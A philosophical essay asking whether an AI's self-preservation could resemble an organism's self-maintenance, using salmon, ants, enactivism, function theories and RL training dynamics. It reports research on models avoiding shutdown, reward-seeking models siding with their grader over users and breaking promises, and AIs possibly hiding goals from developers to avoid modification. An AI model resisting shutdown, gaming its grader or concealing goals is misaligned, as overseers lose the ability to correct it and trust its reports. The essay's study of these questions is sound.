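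Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that the same puzzle arises inside a single body. The heart and lungs keep each other going, but the heart at one moment helps the lungs at the next, and the lungs then help the heart at a later moment. No heartbeat maintains the heart as it was a second earlier. We can call this a loop only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same and ignore when each event occurred. Mossio and Saborido treat semen in successive generations the same way. They say the loop, once described, has no direction in time, so the contribution that completes it can lie in the past, the present or the future, and could even happen only once in the history of life.

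They also deny that the longer-lived system is a lineage. A lineage consists of separate animals, each of which produced the next, while their system is a single pattern of dependence that we can find in the same animals. They think that functions don't depend on whether a father's and a son's semen are one thing or two things of the same type.

The reply shows that the account doesn't have to be historical. The bacterium that chemists build molecule by molecule has no ancestors, so if its machinery for dividing could get a function only from past divisions, it would have none. If Mossio and Saborido are right, the machinery can have a function from the start, because the divisions that complete the loop can be in the future. Their answer seems closer to what a biologist who examined the cell would say.

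Artiga and Martínez have another argument, which matters more here and which Mossio and Saborido don't directly address. Hearts also help to maintain the longer-lived system, since donkeys without hearts would leave no young. Artiga and Martínez see no principled reason why semen should get its function from that system and the heart should not. If the heart's function also comes from that system, then a donkey's heart beats to keep donkeys in existence, and keeping this donkey alive is only part of how it does so. That is very close to what a defender of parity says, with a continuing pattern of organization in place of the genes.

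Bich calls the proposal about parents and offspring "possible yet controversial" and regards organizational and evolutionary approaches as complementary. Organisms also regulate the parts that keep them going, as when the pancreas releases insulin after a meal, and Bich thinks this makes them purposeful in a richer sense than self-production alone. But a salmon's hormones also regulate its decline. If regulation is for maintaining the system that does the regulating, that system can't be just the salmon.

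### The colony as the thing that maintains itself

For the exploding ant, the colony is a more natural unit than a parent and its offspring. The colony also fits the three conditions well. Workers defend and feed it, it raises and feeds them, and the queen, nurses and foragers contribute in different ways. By contrast, Artiga and Martínez doubt that a lineage of birds has distinct parts, unless the individual birds count as parts.

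A colony can also adjust to changes in its condition. When a honeybee nest gets cold, workers shiver to warm the brood, and when it gets too hot they fan their wings. Bich, like Mossio and Saborido, allows for functions in groups of organisms, as long as the group's parts depend on one another in the required way.

Thompson accepts that a colony might be autonomous but denies that it is autopoietic, because its parts are whole animals rather than molecules and its boundary is social and territorial. An enactivist who thinks that only autopoietic systems have their own norms therefore can't use the colony's norms to explain why the ant bursts. The enactivist could require only autonomy instead, but then a system could have norms without making its own material boundary, and a machine could qualify more easily.

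In 2009 the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed a different test, under which a group is an organism if its parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict with one another. A honeybee colony does well by this test, even though its members are separate animals. Worker policing doesn't disqualify the colony, because it keeps a possible conflict small, a little as an immune system controls rogue cells. If such a colony is an organism, a bee that dies after stinging is like a skin cell that the body sheds.

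That comparison helps enactivists less than it may seem to. They say that a single cell has something at stake, and the cells in our bodies produce their own membranes just as bacteria do. But many of these cells die in response to signals, for the good of the body, so enactivists already have to explain how a self-maintaining cell can have a proper role that ends its life. Queller and Strassmann also judge cooperation and conflict by what selection has adapted the parts to do. If enactivists use this test to decide what counts as an organism, they bring evolutionary history back into the definition.

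Treating the colony as the unit that maintains itself doesn't explain reproduction either. A mature ant colony raises winged queens and males, which fly off to mate and found colonies elsewhere. The colony feeds them and gets nothing back, so they don't help maintain it, just as an animal's sperm doesn't help maintain the animal. We would have to widen the unit again to include parent and daughter colonies. And a salmon has no colony, so this approach can't explain its death.

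### The selected-effects account and Garson's objection

The rival *selected-effects account* avoids these questions about units by defining a trait's function historically, as whatever effect natural selection favoured it for. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that this account does what a theory of function should do, which is to separate functions from lucky accidents, explain why traits exist, and allow a trait to have a function it can't perform. For example, some biologists think that zebras have stripes because striped zebras suffered less from biting flies. If so, the function of the stripes is to deter flies, not to entertain tourists, and stripes that fail to deter flies still have that function.

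Garson thinks the usual version is too narrow because it requires something to reproduce. Connections between brain cells don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. In Garson's theory, a trait has a function if its activity caused it to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals in a population. Trial-and-error learning can therefore create functions too, as when a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father and a softer one doesn't.

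This account easily explains the salmon's hormone surge and the ant's bursting, since selection favoured both. It also doesn't require treating a family or colony as a single thing.

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that the organizational account gives functions to too many things, and that three attempts to prevent this all fail. For Garson, helping us breathe is a function of the nose, but holding up our glasses is obviously not. Mossio and colleagues say that holding up glasses can be a secondary function, because glasses help a person get by and the person's body maintains the nose. They even allow that the sound of a heartbeat might have a function, because doctors use it to diagnose illness.

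That does seem too generous, but a theory that includes Garson's clause about lasting longer has a similar problem. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replies that functions arise only within a population, and concedes that earlier statements of the theory created new problems that a more careful one could have avoided. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the same objection with another case, in which organisms would acquire functions by competing with other species. So the objection that a theory assigns functions too freely doesn't clearly favour either side.

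The selected-effects account gives the parity argument only limited support, because it explains what a salmon's heart and hormones are for but not what the salmon itself is for. Bich points out that evolutionary accounts deal with the functions of traits, whereas the organizational account starts from the purposes of the whole organism. A defender of parity therefore needs a further argument about whole organisms to get from "the heart's function is to pump blood" to "the salmon survives in order to spawn".

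### The cost of each choice

Enactivists therefore face a dilemma. If the individual is what maintains itself, then no norm that comes from self-maintenance applies to the salmon's spawning or the ant's bursting. If a family, a lineage or a colony is what maintains itself, then such a norm does apply, but it no longer comes from what the dying animal has at stake. The salmon dies, and the family or lineage that continues includes many other fish.

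The second choice especially weakens the contrast with AI. Enactivists wanted to say that a bacterium's or a salmon's survival serves no further end. But if spawning is right for the salmon because it keeps a longer-lived system going, then the salmon's survival until it spawns also helps keep that system going. Its survival therefore serves a further end, even if that end isn't gene replication.

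The philosopher Daniel Hutto suggested another option for enactivists in a 2011 commentary on Thompson's book. They could derive norms from natural selection, much as Dennett used it to say when an animal that snaps at flies has made a mistake. The octopus's fasting and the ant's bursting would then have a purpose. But the laboratory-built bacterium would have no norms, and enactivists would have to give up their claim that what matters is what an organism is doing now. They would also be conceding to the defender of parity that an organism's purposes come from a history of selection.

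Hutto, however, is concerned with what an organism's responses are aimed at, which is a separate question from whether it has anything to lose. An enactivist could say that selection determines what the responses are aimed at, while self-production determines whether the organism has anything to lose. For example, a frog snaps at flies because selection favored ancestors that did, but the frog itself will starve if it catches none.

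Combining the two in this way closely resembles Delancey's proposal and is probably the best choice for an enactivist. The salmon has a stake in staying alive because it is a precarious individual that maintains itself. Its traits for spawning have a different basis, either in its ancestors or in its connection to its young. Its stake in staying alive can therefore conflict with those traits, as it does when the salmon spawns.

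This keeps the individual's stake in its own life, but it requires giving up a claim that enactivists have often made, that an organism's norms all come from its need to continue. It also allows an organism to have something at stake even when what it does, including staying alive for a time, serves something else. An enactivist who accepts this can't argue that an AI has no stake in its survival just because its survival serves a further goal.

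## Does training do to an AI what selection did to organisms?

Even if an AI's survival can serve a goal and still matter to the AI, a critic could say that AIs and organisms came to protect themselves in completely different ways. Bacteria inherited their repair enzymes from ancestors that natural selection favoured. An agent may avoid interruptions because doing so increased its reward in training. The historical version of the parity argument works only if the two processes are alike in the respects that matter.

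### What varies, what is kept and what is copied

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a grader, often a program that checks the answer, scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

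Reinforcement learning is the stage most like natural selection.

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Organisms, because of mutation and the mixing of genes | A model's attempts at a task, because it chooses its words partly at random |
| What the process keeps | Genes that helped their carriers leave descendants | Changes to the parameters that make high-scoring behaviour more likely |
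| What gets copied | Genes, in every generation | The whole set of parameters, when developers run the model or build on it |
| Whether an individual's persistence affects the outcome | Almost always, since an organism has to live long enough to reproduce | Only if stopping early would lower the score |

Training is closer to learning within one lifetime than to selection among organisms in how it handles failure. A bacterium that fails to repair its membrane dies and can no longer copy its genes, whereas a model that fails at a task continues to the next one with slightly different parameters, much as an animal learns from a mistake. A trained disposition could still have a function, at least on Garson's theory, which counts trial-and-error learning as a source of functions.

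Genes have no exact counterpart in a model either. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing a model by the computations inside it that influence what it does, such as one that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees nearby. These computations gain or lose influence during training. But training can strengthen a computation without copying it, whereas a gene becomes more common only if cells make more copies of it.

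The difference in the last row of the table matters most for the parity argument. If a model answers each question in a few seconds and is never interrupted, training can't favour avoiding interruptions, because there are no interrupted attempts to compare with the others. An agent that works on a program for hours may lose its reward if something stops it halfway, so training could favour avoiding interruptions in that case. Organisms have faced death in every generation, but a model may face few or no threats to its continued operation during training.

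### How a behaviour spreads

Suppose a tenth of the bacteria in a pond have a better way of repairing their membranes, and 80% of these live to divide, compared with 60% of the rest. In the next generation, the share with better repair is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08/0.62,

or about 13%. The odds that a bacterium has it grow by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, every generation, so after eight generations more than half have it. Biologists call the general version of this calculation the replicator equation.

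The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows this approach from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, each batch of training adds

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model tends toward it. Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, meaning how far they score above the other attempts in their group, and κη is a constant that sets how fast the model learns. If the behaviour scores no better than the alternatives, Ā is zero and training does nothing to it.

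In the pond, the odds grow by the same factor whether better repair is rare or common. In training, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts gains only a tenth as much per batch as one that appears in 10% with the same advantage, and a behaviour that never appears gains nothing. So what a model tends to do before reinforcement learning strongly affects what it does afterwards. The Beam team predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined how common a behaviour was after fine-tuning with how much the reward favoured it.

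We shouldn't read too much into the similarity between the equations for selection and learning. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation similar to the replicator equation for groups of learning agents, in which strategies with above-average reward become more common. But the replicator equation also describes two savings accounts. The account with the higher interest rate makes up a growing share of the saver's money, even though nothing is at stake for the account.

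In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Identifying these pressures could help developers address the causes of unwanted traits.

More varied training may also make an AI more likely to end up reasoning about what earns reward, as *Physics of RL* argues using a toy mathematical model. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 attempts during training. If they are all at one kind of task, a trick that works only for that task has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000. According to the paper, even if an AI is very unlikely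 to reason about reward at the start, enough variety in its training can make such reasoning dominant by the end.

Avoiding shutdown might spread for the same reason, since staying on helps with almost any long task. But this would happen only if many of the training tasks included interruptions the agent could avoid.

### Three routes to self-preservation

In tests, models from several developers have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* stresses that researchers designed these tests to provoke such behaviour, and that the results don't show that any model has an animal-like survival drive. It is also hard to infer from the results whether the behaviour comes from reasoning, reinforcement or imitation.

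A model may reason from its goal that it should preserve itself, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Its self-preservation is then instrumental in the reasoning sense, and also in the conditional sense if the model would stop preserving itself once it had achieved the goal. The model doesn't need to have faced threats before. The first time somebody tried to switch it off, a capable model could work out that it needs to stay on.

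Reinforcement learning may instead have given the model a disposition to avoid interruptions, whether or not the model represents its survival as a means to anything. Its self-preservation would then be instrumental in the historical sense. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports a similar suggestion from Palisade Research, which ran the tests with the shutdown script. Training on maths and coding mainly rewards right answers, so it may teach models to get around obstacles. If so, the resemblance to organisms is looser than it looks. Selection favoured survival because survival led to reproduction, whereas training would have favoured getting around obstacles in general, including shutdown scripts.

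A model may also imitate the wish to stay alive that people often express in writing. Having learned to predict such text, it can produce similar words and, if it controls software, act on them. None of the three senses of "instrumental" fits this case well. Training produced the disposition by favouring accurate predictions. But predicting what a frightened character will say improves a model's score whether or not the model itself keeps running, so its own survival was never a means to that improvement.

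Models imitate other models too, because developers often fine-tune a new model on answers that a "teacher" model wrote. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied what they call hereditary traits in Google's Gemini, including a tendency to be confused about the date. They traced the confusion largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed it, but leaving the prompts out of training did not. A disposition to avoid shutdown might pass between models this way. If reinforcement had produced it in the teacher, the new model's disposition would have a history somewhat like an inherited trait's.

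The routes can also work together. A model may learn a behaviour from human text, and reinforcement then makes that behaviour more common if it scores well. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* suggests that weak reinforcement learning might mostly select among human-like characters that a model can already imitate. Strong reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, including strategies that don't resemble any human character.

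We could try to tell the routes apart by giving an agent a task and then letting it learn that the task has become impossible. An agent that avoided shutdown in order to finish the task should stop avoiding it. If reinforcement had produced a fixed disposition, the agent might keep avoiding shutdown, much as castrated salmon keep feeding when they can no longer breed. An agent that was imitating a character should behave differently if we asked it to play a robot that doesn't mind being switched off.

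Only the reinforced disposition closely resembles an organism's self-maintenance, since both would exist because of their past effects and could persist after they stopped being useful. An agent that works out each time why it should stay on is more like a mountaineer who turns back so that she can climb again next year. The parity argument is therefore strongest for an AI that was rewarded in training for avoiding real interruptions.

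### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can sometimes work out what its training favours, whereas a salmon can't find out what natural selection favours. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what models do with this knowledge. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards.

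It is hard to tell whether a model wants to please its grader or to do what its developers intend, because it will behave identically in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. So the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

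The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before seeing any of the documents, the late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so most of the effect came from it breaking its promise less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

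The same pattern appeared across 14 coding evaluations, where the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on. But the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

Reward-seeking is an odd result if we expect training to work like natural selection. Selection favored cats that reproduced, but a neutered cat still pursues food and warmth, not kittens. A reward-seeking AI pursues the thing its training selected for, like a man who cared only about how many descendants he had. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seekers as one type of AI that seeks whatever gets it selected in training.

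This weakens the parity argument for such models. A model that cares only about its score on the present task has a reason to stay on only until the grader has scored it. Its self-preservation would be instrumental in both the reasoning and conditional senses, whereas the evidence from salmon and ants clearly supports only the historical sense.

Højmark and colleagues also allow that a model might seek its grader's approval as a means to something else, such as keeping training from modifying it. Their method can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake, because the model does what the grader rewards in either case.

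### Is AI development a kind of natural selection?

Reinforcement learning changes one model, but developers also compare models, release some, drop others and build on the ones that succeed. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process will turn AIs into selfish, power-hungry competitors. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into new systems.

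In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Organisms mostly inherit from one or two parents and change in small steps. AI companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which blurs lines of descent and weakens selection. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

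Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domesticated animals. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Dog breeders often kept meek and obedient dogs from breeding with aggressive ones, or killed the aggressive ones, so dogs became tamer over generations. Such breeding meets Lewontin's conditions. Similarly, GPT-4's developers decided what to build next. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select AI weapons for being lethal.

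One objection is that an intelligent AI could work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the objection is circular. This reply doesn't quite work, because an AI could hide any goal that its developers might remove, selfish or not, since keeping the goal would help to achieve it. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich know but deliberately set aside.

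A dog breeder sees only how a dog behaves, just as a grader sees only what a model produces. But the late version of o3 could find out what the grader was looking for and act accordingly, which a dog can't do with a breeder.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, they also point out that AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources could be very dangerous, but they add that intelligent AIs might direct their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

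Whether an AI could have real concern for its survival depends little on who does the selecting. A broken leg is bad for a sheep even though farmers bred sheep for their own purposes. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that AI development will produce selfish AIs, but if it did produce one that protected itself, the fact that people had done the selecting wouldn't show that its concern was less real than a sheep's.

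### Does a deployed model have a stake in anything?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry later made a stronger claim about interests. A moth's wing pattern may fool predators even though neither the moth nor its genes intend it to. Boudry argues that the genes still have an interest in the outcome, because it affects how common they will be in later generations. By contrast, if a language model misleads a user after its release, whether it succeeds has no effect on the model's future copying. Boudry concludes that the model only appears to deceive. He quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

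A deployed AI's behaviour can sometimes affect its future. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer may give the next job to the instance of an agent that completed the last one, and that a platform may cut off an instance that breaks a rule. A company is also more likely to keep running a model that people like, and may use its answers to train the next model. Boudry could reply that people make all these decisions. But people also decide which spaniels breed, and Boudry and Friederich grant that it is true, if unhelpful, to say that spaniels have selfish genes.

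The kind of stake that Boudry requires has a bigger problem. If having something at stake means that one's future copying depends on what happens, then a castrated salmon, a mule, and a neutered cat with no relatives to help have nothing at stake. Yet an infection seems to be bad for that cat in the same way it is bad for any other cat.

Boudry could say that a neutered cat inherited its drives from ancestors whose behavior did affect whether their genes were passed on. That is reasonable, but it implies that a stake can outlast the process that produced it. A deployed model is no longer being trained, much as a neutered cat is no longer subject to natural selection. If the cat's ancestry is enough to give it a stake, Boudry needs to explain why a history of reinforcement isn't enough to give the model one.

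Drexler's remark suggests a difference between selection and training. The cat's ancestors were whole animals that lived or died, while training adjusted the model's parameters without putting any running system at risk. The difference is real, though Dawkins would say that selection doesn't preserve whole animals either. Drexler's point is also close to an enactivist's, because it shifts the question from what gets copied to whether there is an individual that could cease to exist.

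Boudry also says that digital systems have narrow goals that depend on context, while evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that are the same in every context. Sockeye salmon fit this description of evolved creatures poorly, because their bodies break themselves down once the hormones of maturity arrive.

### What is left if we stop asking what survival is for

Even if serving a further end doesn't distinguish an organism from an AI, three apparent differences remain: organisms produce themselves, organisms run down without their own activity, and AIs depend on people for their upkeep.

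The important difference between organisms and AI models is that organisms produce themselves, even when they depend completely on others, as many do. Domestic silk moths can't fly, and people have to bring their caterpillars mulberry leaves, but a caterpillar digests the leaves and uses them to grow its own body. A model running in a data centre does nothing comparable with the electricity and spare parts that staff bring.

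Computer memory also decays without constant upkeep. The most common kind of working memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to restore it many times a second. If the power fails, the contents disappear. A running model is therefore fragile in a way, but the circuit does the same work whatever the model does, and there is usually a copy of the parameters on a disk. A bacterium has to do its own repairs, and if it stopped, it would have no such copy to restart from.

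So the best version of the contrast combines self-production with precariousness. An organism does most of the work of maintaining itself, and it would fall apart if it stopped.

In a 2025 article on conscious AI, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living things and not just on computation. He links this view to predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and correct the errors. On ambitious versions of that theory, everything an organism does serves to keep its sensations unsurprising. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks the ambitious versions of predictive processing are probably mistaken.

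Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, who spends most of his life in a den ambushing prey. No female will come to him, so he has to leave to mate, which is dangerous and full of surprises. Seth answers that in cases like this an organism has to let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same. He calls staying in the den "a dead end" in Darwinian terms because the spider never reproduces, even though he regulates his body perfectly well.

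Corals are an even clearer example. Many release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and they reproduce only if others of their species release theirs at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it got the timing right, and its own condition is no better if it did. Genes for good timing become more common, so the population could be said to register the result, but Godfrey-Smith answers that this changes the subject from individuals to populations and makes "prediction" a metaphor.

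Godfrey-Smith uses these examples to criticize claims about prediction, but they are equally a problem for an enactivist who derives every norm from self-maintenance. The spider's journey and the coral's timing serve reproduction, as the defender of parity says. Yet Godfrey-Smith thinks a biological view of consciousness is promising. We can accept that much of what organisms do is for reproduction and still think that being alive makes the difference between them and today's AI.

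*Desire homuncularism* gives a different reason why life might matter. It develops the idea, which Dennett took from Deacon late in his career, that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. A volunteer club's goals come from what its members want, so they shift when new members join, whereas a company goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee. On this view, organisms are like clubs, while the game-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps today's language models, are more like companies.

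Deacon's simplest case needs only two processes that would each run down alone but that interfere with each other so that both last longer. This doesn't require carbon or cells. *Desire homuncularism* accepts that a non-biological system could qualify if its parts actively kept it going instead of just resisting change.

### A machine that repairs itself

Imagine an automatic weather station, built to send its builders weather reports from an island that nobody visits. It has 1,000 parts, and 2% of them wear out every month. Its robot arms, which also wear out, melt down the scrap, make replacements and fit them. When power is low, the station switches off some instruments to keep the repairs going. If the repairs stopped, fewer than 70% of its parts would still work after 18 months (0.98^18 is about 0.695), and we can suppose that the station would then fail for good.

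A defender of parity would say that the station keeps itself going for the sake of the reports, and that a bacterium's ability to keep itself going evolved because it helped genes spread. To say that the bacterium has something to lose and the station doesn't, we need some other difference between them.

Enactivists would disagree about whether the station has something at stake. Those who require only that a system's own activity contribute to its continued existence could accept that it does, because it maintains itself, could cease to exist, and adjusts what it does when its condition gets worse. Stricter enactivists would object that it started from ready-made parts. But if parts fail at random, only about eight of the original 1,000 would be left after 20 years, and the station would have made the replacements.

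A better objection is that the station's parts aren't precarious. A spare chip in a drawer is still a chip years later, while a piece of membrane in a puddle soon drifts apart. This difference is real but not absolute, because an oak's heartwood is dead and can outlast the tree by centuries. But living cells made that wood, and they would have died without constant activity. The station has nothing like those cells, so a strict enactivist could say that the station as a whole is precarious but its parts are not.

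*Desire homuncularism* would probably reach the same verdict for a different reason. A new robot arm doesn't change the station's goals. But if a bacterium acquires an enzyme for digesting a new sugar, that sugar becomes food for it, so its parts help determine what is good for it. The station might be more like the bacterium if each module had to find its own energy and the station's goals emerged from the modules' needs.

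Boudry and Friederich would ask who controls the station's reproduction. It doesn't reproduce, so there is no selection and no reason to expect it to become selfish. They contrast this kind of controlled technology with Robotic Park, an imaginary factory that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes. Behind a huge wall, millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners program its 3-D printers to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich would expect the robots, after many generations, to have something like an animal's agency and to resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

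A robot from the park would have the same kind of history as a salmon, because its tendency to protect itself would exist because of the copies its ancestors left. Suppose engineers then built an exact duplicate of it from a blueprint. For an enactivist, the duplicate would have as much at stake as the original, since both would do the same things to keep going. Boudry would have to deny that the duplicate had a stake, or accept that something can have one without a history of selection.

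Conversely, a computer virus could meet Boudry's condition but not the enactivist one. Most viruses copy themselves without changing, but if one mutated and competed with its relatives, its future copying would depend on what it did. An enactivist would still deny that it had anything at stake, because it would never repair any part of the computers it ran on.
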